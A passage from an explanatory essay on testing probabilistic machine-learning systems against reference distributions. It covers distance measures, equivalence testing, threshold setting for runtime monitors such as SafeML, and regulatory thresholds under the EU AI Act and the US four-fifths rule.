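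Contraction is a reasonable way to estimate a probability, but it can undermine the test. In another example from D'Asaro and colleagues, a coin lands heads once in ten tosses, and this result fails the test against a fair coin's probability of 0.5. The same result passes once they assume that the coin's probability of heads is 0.3, and it would pass against any reference from 0.0025 to 0.445. If the tester set the reference by maximum likelihood, it would equal the observed frequency, and the gap would be zero whatever the process did. A pass is evidence only if the tester had some reason for the reference other than the data under test.

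### What the theorems guarantee

D'Asaro and colleagues use the strong law of large numbers to prove that, if the context gives the real probability of an output, the observed frequency approaches that probability, with probability 1, as the runs accumulate. They extend this result to processes built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "if". Their subject reduction theorem guarantees that the calculus can derive any frequency that evaluating a process yields. Their progress theorem states that either a process will count as trustworthy after further runs, or it is untrustworthy.

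The law of large numbers guarantees that a coin with a 0.35 probability of heads will land heads about 35% of the time over many tosses, but not that a particular coin has that probability, let alone that it should.

A further theorem, on output preservation, would be especially useful for large systems, but it is false as printed. According to the theorem, if the frequencies of several processes are each within ε of their references, the frequency of their combination is also within ε. D'Asaro and colleagues infer from this that combining trustworthy parts preserves trust. For a counterexample, suppose two independent processes should each succeed with probability 0.9, but each succeeds in every run. Each frequency is 0.1 from its reference. The reference for both succeeding together is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the observed frequency is 1, so the gap is 0.19.

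The gap between two products can be almost as large as the sum of the two separate gaps, but the proof assumes it can't exceed the larger one. The rule that recovers one output's frequency by subtracting another from a total has the same problem. The error is easy to fix, but the corrected bound is 2ε for two parts and grows with each part added. A developer who has tested the parts of a system to within 0.05 therefore can't assume that the whole is within 0.05, and should either test the whole separately or accept a looser threshold.

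### Four measures of distance

The gap |a − f| is computed for one output at a time. This is enough for a coin, because any shortage of heads is an equal excess of tails. But a system with many outputs can have a small gap for each one and still differ noticeably from its reference distribution. Suppose a loaded die has probabilities that are 0.05 too high for each of 1, 2 and 3, and 0.05 too low for each of 4, 5 and 6. The probability of throwing 3 or less is then 0.15 too high. TPTND can detect this if the tester thinks to treat "1, 2 or 3" as a single output. A measure of distance between whole distributions detects it without the tester having to guess which outputs to group.

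Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten such measures and advise care in choosing among them. Total variation is the simplest. For each output, take the difference between its probabilities under the two distributions, ignoring the sign, then add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. For the loaded die it is 0.15. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) shows that with only two possible outputs it reduces to the difference between two probabilities, so TPTND's test of a coin is a test of total variation distance.

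Total variation also limits how much a decision's average loss can differ between two distributions. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the total variation, a standard result used in *Approximate Computation via Decision-Theoretic Simulability* (Akdemir, 2026). If losses can reach 1,000, the limit is 1,000 times larger, so even a small total variation may allow a large difference.

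The Kullback-Leibler divergence works with ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence from P to Q is zero when P and Q are identical and has no upper limit. An output that never occurs under P contributes nothing to the sum. If an output can occur under P but has probability zero under Q, the divergence is infinite. The divergence from P to Q generally differs from the divergence from Q to P, so it is not a metric, because a metric is the same in both directions.

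The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is always defined, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes, because any output that occurs under P or Q also occurs under M. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that it reaches this maximum exactly when the two distributions have no outputs in common. It is not a metric, but *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that its square root is.

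These three measures ignore what the outputs are. If a system should predict a delivery in two days, they treat a prediction of three days and a prediction of thirty as equally wrong. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It starts from a cost d(x, y) for replacing output x with output y, and finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)]

Here X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, E is the average, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing X with Y. If P is a heap of sand that has to be moved into the shape of Q, the Wasserstein distance is the amount of sand times how far it travels, under the plan that makes this total smallest. If any two different points are counted as a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*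 (2025) explains.

### Two faulty systems compared

The choice of measure can change which of two systems counts as closer to the reference distribution. For example, a medical screening system might sort people into "healthy", "minor illness" and "serious illness", with a reference distribution of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). One faulty system never reports a serious illness and has the output distribution (0.50, 0.50, 0). Another reports serious illness as often as it should but says "healthy" too often, with the output distribution (0.60, 0.39, 0.01). The divergences below use natural logarithms.

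| Measure | Never reports serious illness | Reports "healthy" too often |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Kullback-Leibler, reference to output | infinite | 0.021 |
| Kullback-Leibler, output to reference | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0051 |
| Wasserstein, every confusion costs 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein, missing a serious illness costs at least 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

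In the last row, confusing "healthy" with "minor illness" costs 1, confusing "minor" with "serious" costs 20, and confusing "healthy" with "serious" costs 21.

The system that never reports a serious illness is ten times closer to the reference in total variation, because it has moved only 1% of the probability. Total variation measures how much probability is in the wrong place, regardless of which outputs are affected. The measure suits a tester who cares about performance on most cases and regards all confusions as about equally bad.

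The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference to the output is infinite for the same system, because the reference contains an output that the system never gives. The divergence in the other direction is infinite if the system gives an output that the reference excludes, such as a diagnosis that doesn't exist. The two directions correspond to the two halves of the older standard that a program should do everything in its specification and nothing else. A tester can measure from the reference to the output to catch omissions, and in the other direction to catch forbidden outputs.

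The divergence is infinite when a system never produces an output that the reference distribution includes, but it can be small when the system produces that output very rarely. A system that reported serious illness one time in a thousand, a tenth as often as it should, would have the output distribution (0.50, 0.499, 0.001) and a divergence from the reference of only 0.014. That is lower than the 0.021 of the system that reports "healthy" too often.

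The divergence is also difficult to estimate. Because the serious diagnosis is rare, even a perfect system would fail to produce it in 100 runs about 37% of the time, and a tester who put the observed frequencies into the formula would then get an infinite divergence. The tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the diagnosis at least once. Testers usually avoid the infinite result by adding a small count to every output, but the estimate then depends on the count they choose.

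Jensen-Shannon never becomes infinite, but here it barely distinguishes the two faults, and it still places the system that misses every serious illness closer to the reference. The Wasserstein distance can rank them either way. If all confusions count equally, it agrees with total variation, but if missing a serious illness counts twenty times as much as any other confusion, the system that does so is twice as far from the reference as the other. The ranking depends on somebody's judgment about which mistakes matter, and the Wasserstein distance makes that judgment explicit. Total variation and the Wasserstein distance can differ widely, as in an example that Gibbs and Su take from the mathematician Richard Dudley. A system should always output 0, but once in every n runs it outputs n. As n grows, total variation shrinks towards zero because the errors become rarer, while the Wasserstein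 distance stays at 1 because they become larger at the same rate.

Pinsker's inequality, which Akdemir states, guarantees that the total variation is at most ε if the Kullback-Leibler divergence is at most 2ε². For the system that says "healthy" too often, this gives a limit of 0.102, just above the actual total variation of 0.10. A small total variation does not guarantee a small divergence, since one of the systems above has a total variation of 0.01 and an infinite divergence.

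Some scores give no guarantee without further information. Akdemir discusses maximum mean discrepancy, a score that developers use to train systems that imitate a distribution. Even when two distributions never give the same output, and so have the largest possible total variation, a tester can make the score arbitrarily small by changing the scale of one of its settings. A claim that a system is "within 0.05 of the reference" therefore means little unless the tester names the measure and, where relevant, its settings.

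### Overall, joint and within-group comparison

All the measures so far can be applied to the overall distribution of outputs, which does not record which input produced each output. Total variation can also be defined as the smallest possible probability that X and Y differ, when X follows one distribution, Y follows the other, and the two may be paired in any way. A distance of zero between the outputs and the true answers therefore shows that some pairing would make every output correct. The system may have produced a different pairing, as the lender did by approving the right number of applicants but choosing the wrong people.

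The remedy is to compare joint distributions, which show how often each input occurs with each output. The face classifier's overall totals matched the true ones, but of every hundred faces, five were men labelled "female" and five were women labelled "male". Neither combination occurs in the ground truth. The total variation between the joint distributions is 0.10, which is the error rate. Total variation between joint distributions always equals the error rate when each input has a single right answer and the system gives it a single output.

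Even a joint comparison can hide a large mismatch within a small group. If the groups are the same size in both distributions, the joint total variation is the average of the distances within the groups, weighted by group size. The distance is 0 for typical faces and 1, the maximum, for untypical faces. Untypical faces are a tenth of the population, so the joint distance is 0.10. If they were a hundredth of the population, the joint distance would be 0.01, but the system would still be wrong about every one of them. Akdemir notes, in a more general setting, that the mismatch between two overall distributions never exceeds the largest mismatch for a particular case, but a small overall mismatch does not imply a small mismatch in every case.

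The CV software is a practical example. D'Asaro and colleagues begin by sorting its outputs into four categories, men and women who were shortlisted and men and women who were not, but the test they work through concerns the share of women on the shortlist. Suppose 90 men and 10 women apply, and the software shortlists five of each. The shortlist matches a population that is half female, but the software has chosen 50% of the women and under 6% of the men. The applicants' qualifications might or might not justify this difference, but comparing the shortlist with the population would not reveal it.

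Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, give a similar reason for looking inside groups. They describe a fictional credit-scoring model that performs well overall but discriminates against some subgroups by ethnicity and marital status. Their calculus, a successor to TPTND, lets a user query the probability of an output for people with specified attributes, for example a divorced woman of 27. They use it to check whether a retrained version of a trusted model gives sufficiently similar probabilities. Because the original model is the reference, a faithful copy of a discriminatory model would pass.

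### The cost in data

Comparing within groups requires many more observations, because each group needs enough of its own. A small sample can establish little. In an example from D'Asaro and colleagues, a suspicious die lands on 5 in five of ten throws, and the 95% interval for the probability of a 5 runs from 0.19 to 0.81. After 20 more throws, three of which land on 5, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.46. A fair die's probability of 1/6 is outside the first interval but inside the second, so the die fails the comparison after ten throws and passes after thirty. However, the second interval is also consistent with a die that lands on 5 almost half the time.

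Estimating a frequency near one half to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 runs. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a tester who samples people at random needs about 10,000 people to find 100 members of the group. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide the population into 1,024 groups, and testing them all to this precision would take more than 100,000 people even if the groups were equally large. A full joint comparison is infeasible when the inputs are photographs, since almost every photograph occurs only once.

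When a system passes unless the data refute the match, it passes more easily for small groups, because they supply little data and their intervals are wide. If ten members of a minority apply for something and five succeed, every reference success rate from 0.19 to 0.81 passes. The test is therefore weakest for the people whom the overall comparison is most likely to overlook. A tester can address this by deliberately collecting more examples from small groups instead of sampling at random, or by reporting the width of the interval along with the verdict.

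One can also compare joint distributions using a limited set of tests. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) proposes a standard of this kind for systems that predict probabilities. It compares two sources of data, both of which draw people from the same population. The first source pairs each person with what really happened to them, and the second pairs each person with an outcome drawn at random with the predicted probability. The predictor meets the standard if no test in a chosen class, given a single pair, responds differently to the two sources by more than a small amount ε.

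The choice of tests determines how strict the standard is. A single test that looks only at the outcome compares outcomes overall. Tests that check whether the person belongs to a certain group and had a certain outcome compare outcomes by group. With every possible test included, the standard would be a threshold on the total variation distance between the joint distributions. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) mentions stronger versions, in which the tests may also use information about the predictor or examine several people at once. A tester with limited data can thus choose the tests that matter most, but will have no guarantee about the rest.

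### Success on one task

A system's evaluation result on one task need not carry over to others, though developers often hope it will. Akdemir shows this using the statistician Lucien Le Cam's theory of when one source of information can stand in for another. The theory's measure, called deficiency, is the worst-case total variation distance between the second source and the best imitation of it that can be produced by processing the first.

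In Akdemir's example, a full observation consists of two yes-or-no facts, u and v, and a compressed version keeps only u. For instance, u could be whether a scan shows a fracture and v whether it shows a tumour, with a summary that mentions only fractures. Anyone can report u perfectly from the summary, so a test on this task finds no error.

Suppose someone tries to reconstruct the full observation from the summary. For a given value of u, the summary is the same whether v is "yes" or "no", so the reconstruction must follow the same distribution in both cases. But the total variation distance between the two true observations is 1. Since total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, any single distribution must be at least ½ away from one of them. Guessing v with a fair coin achieves exactly ½ in both cases, so no reconstruction has a smaller worst-case distance. The distance is therefore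 0 on the tested task but ½ for the full observation, and further testing on fractures would not reveal this.

Conversely, if someone could use the summary to imitate the full observation to within ε in every case, they could also use it to make any decision with losses between 0 and 1, and their average loss would be within ε of what the full observation would give. Akdemir presents these bounds as consequences of Le Cam's classical theory, which makes them easier to rely on. They support testing the joint distribution where possible, because closeness there covers many tasks at once.

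Full closeness is a strict requirement, though. Akdemir shows that when every input has exactly one right answer, the distance is the highest probability of a wrong answer on any input. A slightly wrong answer counts the same as a very wrong one. A developer who accepts near misses has to choose a coarser target, such as "within two days of the true delivery date", or limit the claim to a stated set of decisions. With the claim limited in this way, the fracture summary would pass as a tool for reporting fractures, with no claim made about tumours.

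## Who sets the threshold, and on what grounds?

D'Asaro and colleagues mostly set the threshold using a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how large a gap chance alone could easily produce in a given number of runs, but not how large a gap would be acceptable. In the doctoral thesis *Bias and Miscomputation*, which reworks the paper written with Buda and Primiero, Manganini describes training as ending when the system "satisfactorily approximates" the performance its designer intended. On this description, the designer decides how close is close enough, but still needs a reason for that choice.

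### Detectable and acceptable differences

Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the tosses do not refute the claim that the coin is fair. They hardly support it either, since the 95% interval for the coin's probability of heads runs from 0.07 to 0.65.

A second coin lands heads 502,000 times in a million tosses, or 50.2% of the time. For a million tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points, so this result is four standard deviations from 50%. A fair coin would produce a gap this large about once in 16,000 batches of a million tosses, so the second coin is almost certainly biased. But someone who bet one euro on tails at every toss would lose only 0.4 cents per toss on average.

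The second result is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it, but it may have no practical significance, meaning the difference is too small to matter. The distinction matters for learned models because hardly any of them match a reference distribution exactly. With enough data, a test for an exact match will reject almost every model, including very good ones.

Equivalence testing avoids this problem. The tester first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then treats the system as unacceptable until the data show that the gap is smaller. The usual procedure uses two tests. For a coin that should be within 0.05 of fair, one test must rule out a probability of heads of 0.45 or less, and the other must rule out 0.55 or more. If the tester runs both at the 5% level, the coin passes exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 0.45 and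 0.55. A coin outside the margin then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

| Result | 90% interval for heads | Refutes a fair coin? | Shows the coin is within 0.05 of fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 10 | 0.09 to 0.61 | No | No |
| 30 heads in 100 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Yes | No |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 | No | Yes |
| 502,000 heads in 1,000,000 | 0.501 to 0.503 | Yes | Yes |

There is too little evidence about the first coin for it to fail an ordinary test or to pass an equivalence test. Under an ordinary test, a system can likewise pass for a small group because there is little data on that group. Equivalence testing removes this advantage, because a developer with data on only a few people could not show that the system works acceptably for them.

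The test can require a lot of data. A perfectly fair coin needs about 1,080 tosses to have a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05, and about 27,000 with a margin of 0.01. A developer who can't collect that much data can widen the margin, but then has to defend the wider one.

Medicines regulators use equivalence tests for generic drugs. They generally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%. Regulators set these limits, and the manufacturer runs the trial. The statistics would work just as well with other limits, so the choice of limits needs some other justification.

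### What an error costs

One justification comes from the costs of errors. Suppose a lender earns €1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €4,000 on each default. If an applicant's probability of repaying is p, approving the loan brings in, on average,

1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) = 5,000p − 4,000

euros. Refusing brings in nothing, so the lender should approve applicants whose probability is above 0.8.

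The same costs determine how accurate the model's probabilities need to be. If every predicted probability is within δ of the true one, the model can cause a wrong decision only about applicants whose true probability is within δ of 0.8. By the formula, a wrong decision about such an applicant costs at most €5,000δ. If the lender will accept an average loss of €100 per applicant from the model's inaccuracy, it can allow δ to be 100/5,000 = 0.02. Because there are only two outcomes, this is also a threshold on the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions for each applicant.

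The answer depends on whose costs the lender counts. Suppose every refused applicant who would have repaid has to borrow elsewhere, at an extra cost of €3,000. If the calculation includes this cost, the advantage of approving over refusing becomes 8,000p − 4,000. The cut-off falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the largest acceptable δ falls to 0.0125. An applicant with a 0.7 probability of repaying would then get the loan instead of being refused, but the lender has no commercial reason to include the applicants' extra cost.

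The harm from some errors is also much harder to estimate than the loss on a bad loan. A prison service that uses a risk score would have to weigh the harm of holding someone who would not have reoffended against the harm of a crime committed by someone it released. People disagree about how to compare these harms, and a formula can't resolve that disagreement.

### Comparison with people and with older systems

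When developers can't agree on costs, they often compare the system with people who do the same work. In one test, for example, people recognised about 99% of the signs in a widely used collection of German traffic-sign images. Such a figure gives some idea of what is achievable. If two radiologists agree on only 85% of scans, it makes little sense to require a model to agree with one of them on at least 95%, because the other radiologist would fail too.

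A model can match the human error rate while making different errors. People who misread one sign in a hundred probably have trouble with dirty or distant signs. A model trained without a certain type of sign may misread every instance of it, including clean ones close by. The human error rate also depends on which people the developer tests and under what conditions, since a rested specialist with plenty of time makes fewer errors than a tired one at the end of a shift.

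The model could also be judged against the system it would replace, since the buyer is choosing between the two. But this comparison can mislead if it uses a single number. For example, if a replacement were allowed to be at most one percentage point less accurate, Singh and Castillo's method could replace RisCanvi in Catalan prisons, even though the method flags about five times as many people as likely to reoffend.

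If each new version of a system is allowed to be one point less accurate than the one it replaces, ten replacements can lower accuracy by ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Testers can prevent this by comparing every version with the original, provided the original was good enough.

### Tuning on past failures

Developers can also choose a threshold by examining cases the model got wrong. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) does this for SafeML, a method of monitoring classifiers in use. SafeML measures how far the distribution of a batch of incoming data is from that of the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can ask a human operator to take over. SafeML's inventors had found that accuracy tends to fall as this distance grows, but had not explained how to choose the threshold or the batch size.

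Farhad and colleagues first set the batch size using power analysis, which calculates how many observations a test needs to have a given chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The largest number it returned for their driving data was 91. They multiplied this by 1.3 and settled on 120, or four seconds of simulated driving at 30 frames a second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in that time. Consecutive frames tend to resemble each other, so 120 of them probably contain less information than 120 independent observations.

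To find a threshold, they ran the trained model on test data, picked out the items it misclassified, and used the distance between these and a sample of the training data as the starting threshold. They then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, counting at each step how many bad batches the monitor still caught and how many good ones caused a false alarm.

The driving data came from CARLA, a simulator in which Farhad and colleagues set up safe, moderate and dangerous drivers. Misclassified items were much further from the training data than correctly classified ones, with average distances of 0.083 and 0.019 for one classifier. These are Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The moderate driver kept to the speed limit but ignored half the traffic signs, and for this driver they found a suitable threshold with all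 of their four distance measures except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. The dangerous driver drove 30% above the limit and ignored every sign. A reliable warning would matter most for this driver, but the results were far worse, and there were more false alarms for each bad batch caught.

Their definition of a bad batch also limits what these results show. They counted a batch as good if the model classified 80% of its frames correctly, and as bad only if it got all 120 wrong. A batch with half its frames wrong belonged to neither group, so the results don't show how well the thresholds work when performance is moderately bad.

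Farhad and colleagues tested traffic signs using the German collection mentioned above. Their model was right 99.73% of the time, which left too few errors to study, so they excluded one class of sign and treated it as outside the model's scope. This lowered accuracy to 97.5%. With enough images in a batch, the distance completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But most of the errors involved the excluded class, so the experiment mainly shows that the monitor can detect an unfamiliar kind of sign. It is weaker evidence that the monitor can detect misreadings of familiar signs.

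Later research casts doubt on how far past failures can guide the choice. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors for image classifiers, each against nine threats, including blurred pictures, unfamiliar objects and images altered to deceive the model. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on both ordinary images and examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Examples of the other eight threats did not make up for lacking examples of the right one, and adding them to examples of the right one made the threshold worse, apparently because the unrelated failures had such varied scores. For developers who do not know what threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone.

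The developer also has to choose which score to optimise when tuning the threshold. Optimising F1, a common score, produced a threshold that rejected every image in 116 of 864 trials. After Dang and colleagues corrected for this, F1 still produced cautious monitors that caught more errors, while an alternative score produced monitors that rejected fewer correct predictions. In choosing between the scores, the developer judges, at least implicitly, how serious a missed error is compared with a rejected correct prediction.

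Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three things a monitor might check: whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, whether an input resembles the training data, and whether the model is making an error. They cite earlier work that found that distance from the training data is at best a rough proxy for errors, since a model may handle an unfamiliar input well and get a familiar one wrong. They therefore judge each kind of monitor by the share of dangerous images it catches and the share of safe images it wrongly rejects.

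Under this classification, the traffic-sign monitor of Farhad and colleagues checks for model errors, because it measures distances between features from the network's last layer rather than between the images. An alarm might therefore mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misinterpreted it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a version of SafeML that uses such internal features, and extensions to regression and to data collected over time.

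Dario and colleagues tried their three monitors on a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. One monitor measures four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and flags the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training data, for instance among the most extreme 1% of values. If the four properties were unrelated, this cut-off would flag about 4% of ordinary images. The cut-off limits false alarms, but it is set without considering the danger of misreading a runway.

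Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported similar difficulties. They said they lacked suitable conditions for a monitor to check, and found it unclear how a model's confidence relates to its correctness. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies. This recommendation fits the results of Dang and colleagues, but it leaves the developer exposed to threats that the analysis missed.

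### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or filter job applications, so the lender's model and the CV software in the earlier examples would normally count as high-risk.

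Four provisions of the act bear on the threshold. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes them in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of that purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

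The word "prior" in Article 9 rules out the most obvious abuse, which is to look at the results and then choose a threshold that the system passes. But the article gives no figures and doesn't specify how much evidence a pass requires. Suppose a provider sets a threshold of 90% accuracy, and the system gets 92 of 100 test cases right. The observed accuracy is above the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 85% to 96%, so the true accuracy could well be below 90%. Under the logic of equivalence testing, the provider would need more data.

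"Sufficiently representative" is also a threshold without a number. The provider has to judge whether the data meet it for the system's intended purpose, much as safety engineers judge a system within stated operating conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which would be outside the operating conditions of a sign detector for cars sold in Europe. Existing data may fit such conditions poorly. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 images in a public training set met the landing conditions they had defined, and they discarded the rest.

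The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has officially recognised, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason when it proposed postponing the duties.

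Standards may leave the choice of threshold to the user. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML as a technique, but also that tuning SafeML's threshold "remains a challenge". A provider could adopt a recognised method and still have little guidance on how large a distance to accept.

### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has long had a numerical threshold that employers do not choose. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold. The employer can then defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related.

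The legal doctrine behind the rule goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* recounts, the Supreme Court held that the company's education and test requirements were unlawful because they disproportionately excluded racial minorities. The Court did not specify how large a difference had to be to count as disproportionate. Soon afterwards, a committee advising California's fair employment commission proposed 80%, reportedly as a compromise between members who favoured 70% and others who favoured 90%. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted that figure in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

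Statisticians have criticised the rule for ignoring the number of applicants. If an employer tossed a fair coin to decide on each of ten men and ten women, the procedure would treat everyone alike, but the ratio of the two groups' selection rates would fall below four-fifths about 56% of the time. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, an employer could select 50% of the men and 42% of the women and pass with a ratio of 0.84, although the difference is more than 11 standard errors and women would get 800 fewer jobs than men.

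The guidelines allow for both problems. Agencies may disregard a large difference that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and may act on a smaller one that is both statistically and practically significant. These exceptions make the rule more sensible, but also less fixed than its name suggests.

Because the rule uses a ratio, the same gap between selection rates also counts for more when the rates are low. An employer who selects 2% of men and 1% of women fails with a ratio of 0.50, while one who selects all the men and 80% of the women passes with a ratio of exactly 0.80. The second gap affects one woman in five, compared with one in a hundred for the first. Still, the rule compares each group's selection rate, so it would flag the CV software that shortlisted equal numbers of men and women from very unequal numbers of applicants. The men's selection rate was only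 about a ninth of the women's, and the employer would have to explain why.

In 2026 the four-fifths rule is at risk of being withdrawn. After an executive order by President Trump in April 2025, the EEOC stopped pursuing complaints that allege only disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm from a policy that looks neutral. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) describes the steps that followed. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act insofar as they envisage liability for unequal effects alone. On October 16 the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines. These parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact,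 which contains the four-fifths rule. The EEOC planned to issue the final rule in November, with effect from January 2027. Until the final rule takes effect, the EEOC's guidelines still apply to private employers.

If the guidelines were withdrawn, employers would still face liability under the Civil Rights Act. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns that employers would lose the legal protection they gain from validating their tests under the guidelines, while applicants could still sue them. Courts would then have to assess differences in selection rates without the agencies' benchmark.

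A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. Together with a plan to abolish employers' annual workforce reports, it could remove the main federal duty to collect data on applicants' race, sex and ethnicity. Without such data, nobody can calculate the four-fifths ratio or test any other threshold for differences between groups.

### When the provider chooses both metric and threshold

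There are good reasons to give a provider some freedom in setting the threshold. It usually knows the system and its likely failures better than a regulator does, and no single figure would suit every high-risk system. An accuracy of 95% may be impossible for a credit model, because applicants' records do not determine who will repay. The same accuracy would be far too low for a system that helps land aircraft.

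But a provider who chooses both the metric and the threshold can make the test very easy. For example, if 1% of patients are seriously ill, the screening system that never reports a serious illness is right 99% of the time, provided it makes no other errors. The system would pass if the provider had committed in advance to a threshold of 95% accuracy, but it would fail a requirement to detect at least 90% of serious illnesses. Fixing the test beforehand does not help here, because the provider can predict the result.

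Even the definition of an error can affect the result. Dario and colleagues count a runway as correctly located only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. They note that most applications use 50%. At that threshold, some of the same model's errors would count as correct detections.

The AI Act requires providers to justify their metrics in the technical documentation, and authorities can object that a metric does not suit the system's intended purpose. But the provider also writes the description of that purpose, and can make a test easier by describing the purpose more narrowly. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including those for hiring and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so outsiders might not examine its choice of metric until the system is in use.

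Buyers also lose the ability to compare products. If one company declares overall accuracy and another the share of serious illnesses its system detects, a hospital can't tell from that which system is better. Patients and loan applicants have even less influence, although they suffer much of the harm that a threshold allows.

The practice for generic drugs suggests a division of labour. A regulator could set a few metrics and margins for one kind of product, after consulting the people its errors affect. For medical screening, the regulator might require that the lower end of the confidence interval for the share of serious illnesses detected be above 90%. The provider would still run the tests and could add metrics suited to its own system.

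## What if the training data are the reference?

The face classifier described by Buda and colleagues learned only from typical faces, so any label it gives a man with feminine features is wrong under one of two references, the training sample or the world. The label "female", for example, fits the sample but is wrong in the world.

Real systems have the same problem. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) write in *Fairness Through Feedback* that automatic gender recognition often relies on visible features that are at best correlated with sex. Buda and colleagues note that the resulting errors can harm minorities such as transgender men. The usual terminology also makes the two references easy to confuse. In an article published by The Rubin, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League notes that machine-learning researchers call the labels in training data "ground truth", even when the labels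 record the perceived gender of a face.

The training sample contains no photograph of this man, so it does not pair his face with any label. We can say that "male" departs from the sample only if we describe faces by their features. His photograph matches 50 training examples, all labelled "female", if we describe it as "a face with feminine features", but it matches none if we describe it pixel by pixel. Someone must therefore choose a description before the sample can serve as a reference for new faces.

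### Training reduces a distance

The training data have practical advantages as a reference. They exist before the system does, in a form that a computer can count, whereas nobody has a complete record of the world or of the designer's intention. Outsiders may lack access, since companies rarely release the training data of commercial language models (Das and Srivastava, 2026, *Innovation*), but the developers have the data and can easily measure the model against them.

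A better reason is that training itself reduces a distance to the data. The engines that train classifiers and language models usually minimise a loss called cross-entropy. If P(x) is how often x occurs in the data and Q(x) is the probability the model gives it, the cross-entropy is

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

Adding Σ P(x) log P(x) and subtracting it again leaves the value unchanged and gives

H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) − Σ P(x) log P(x)

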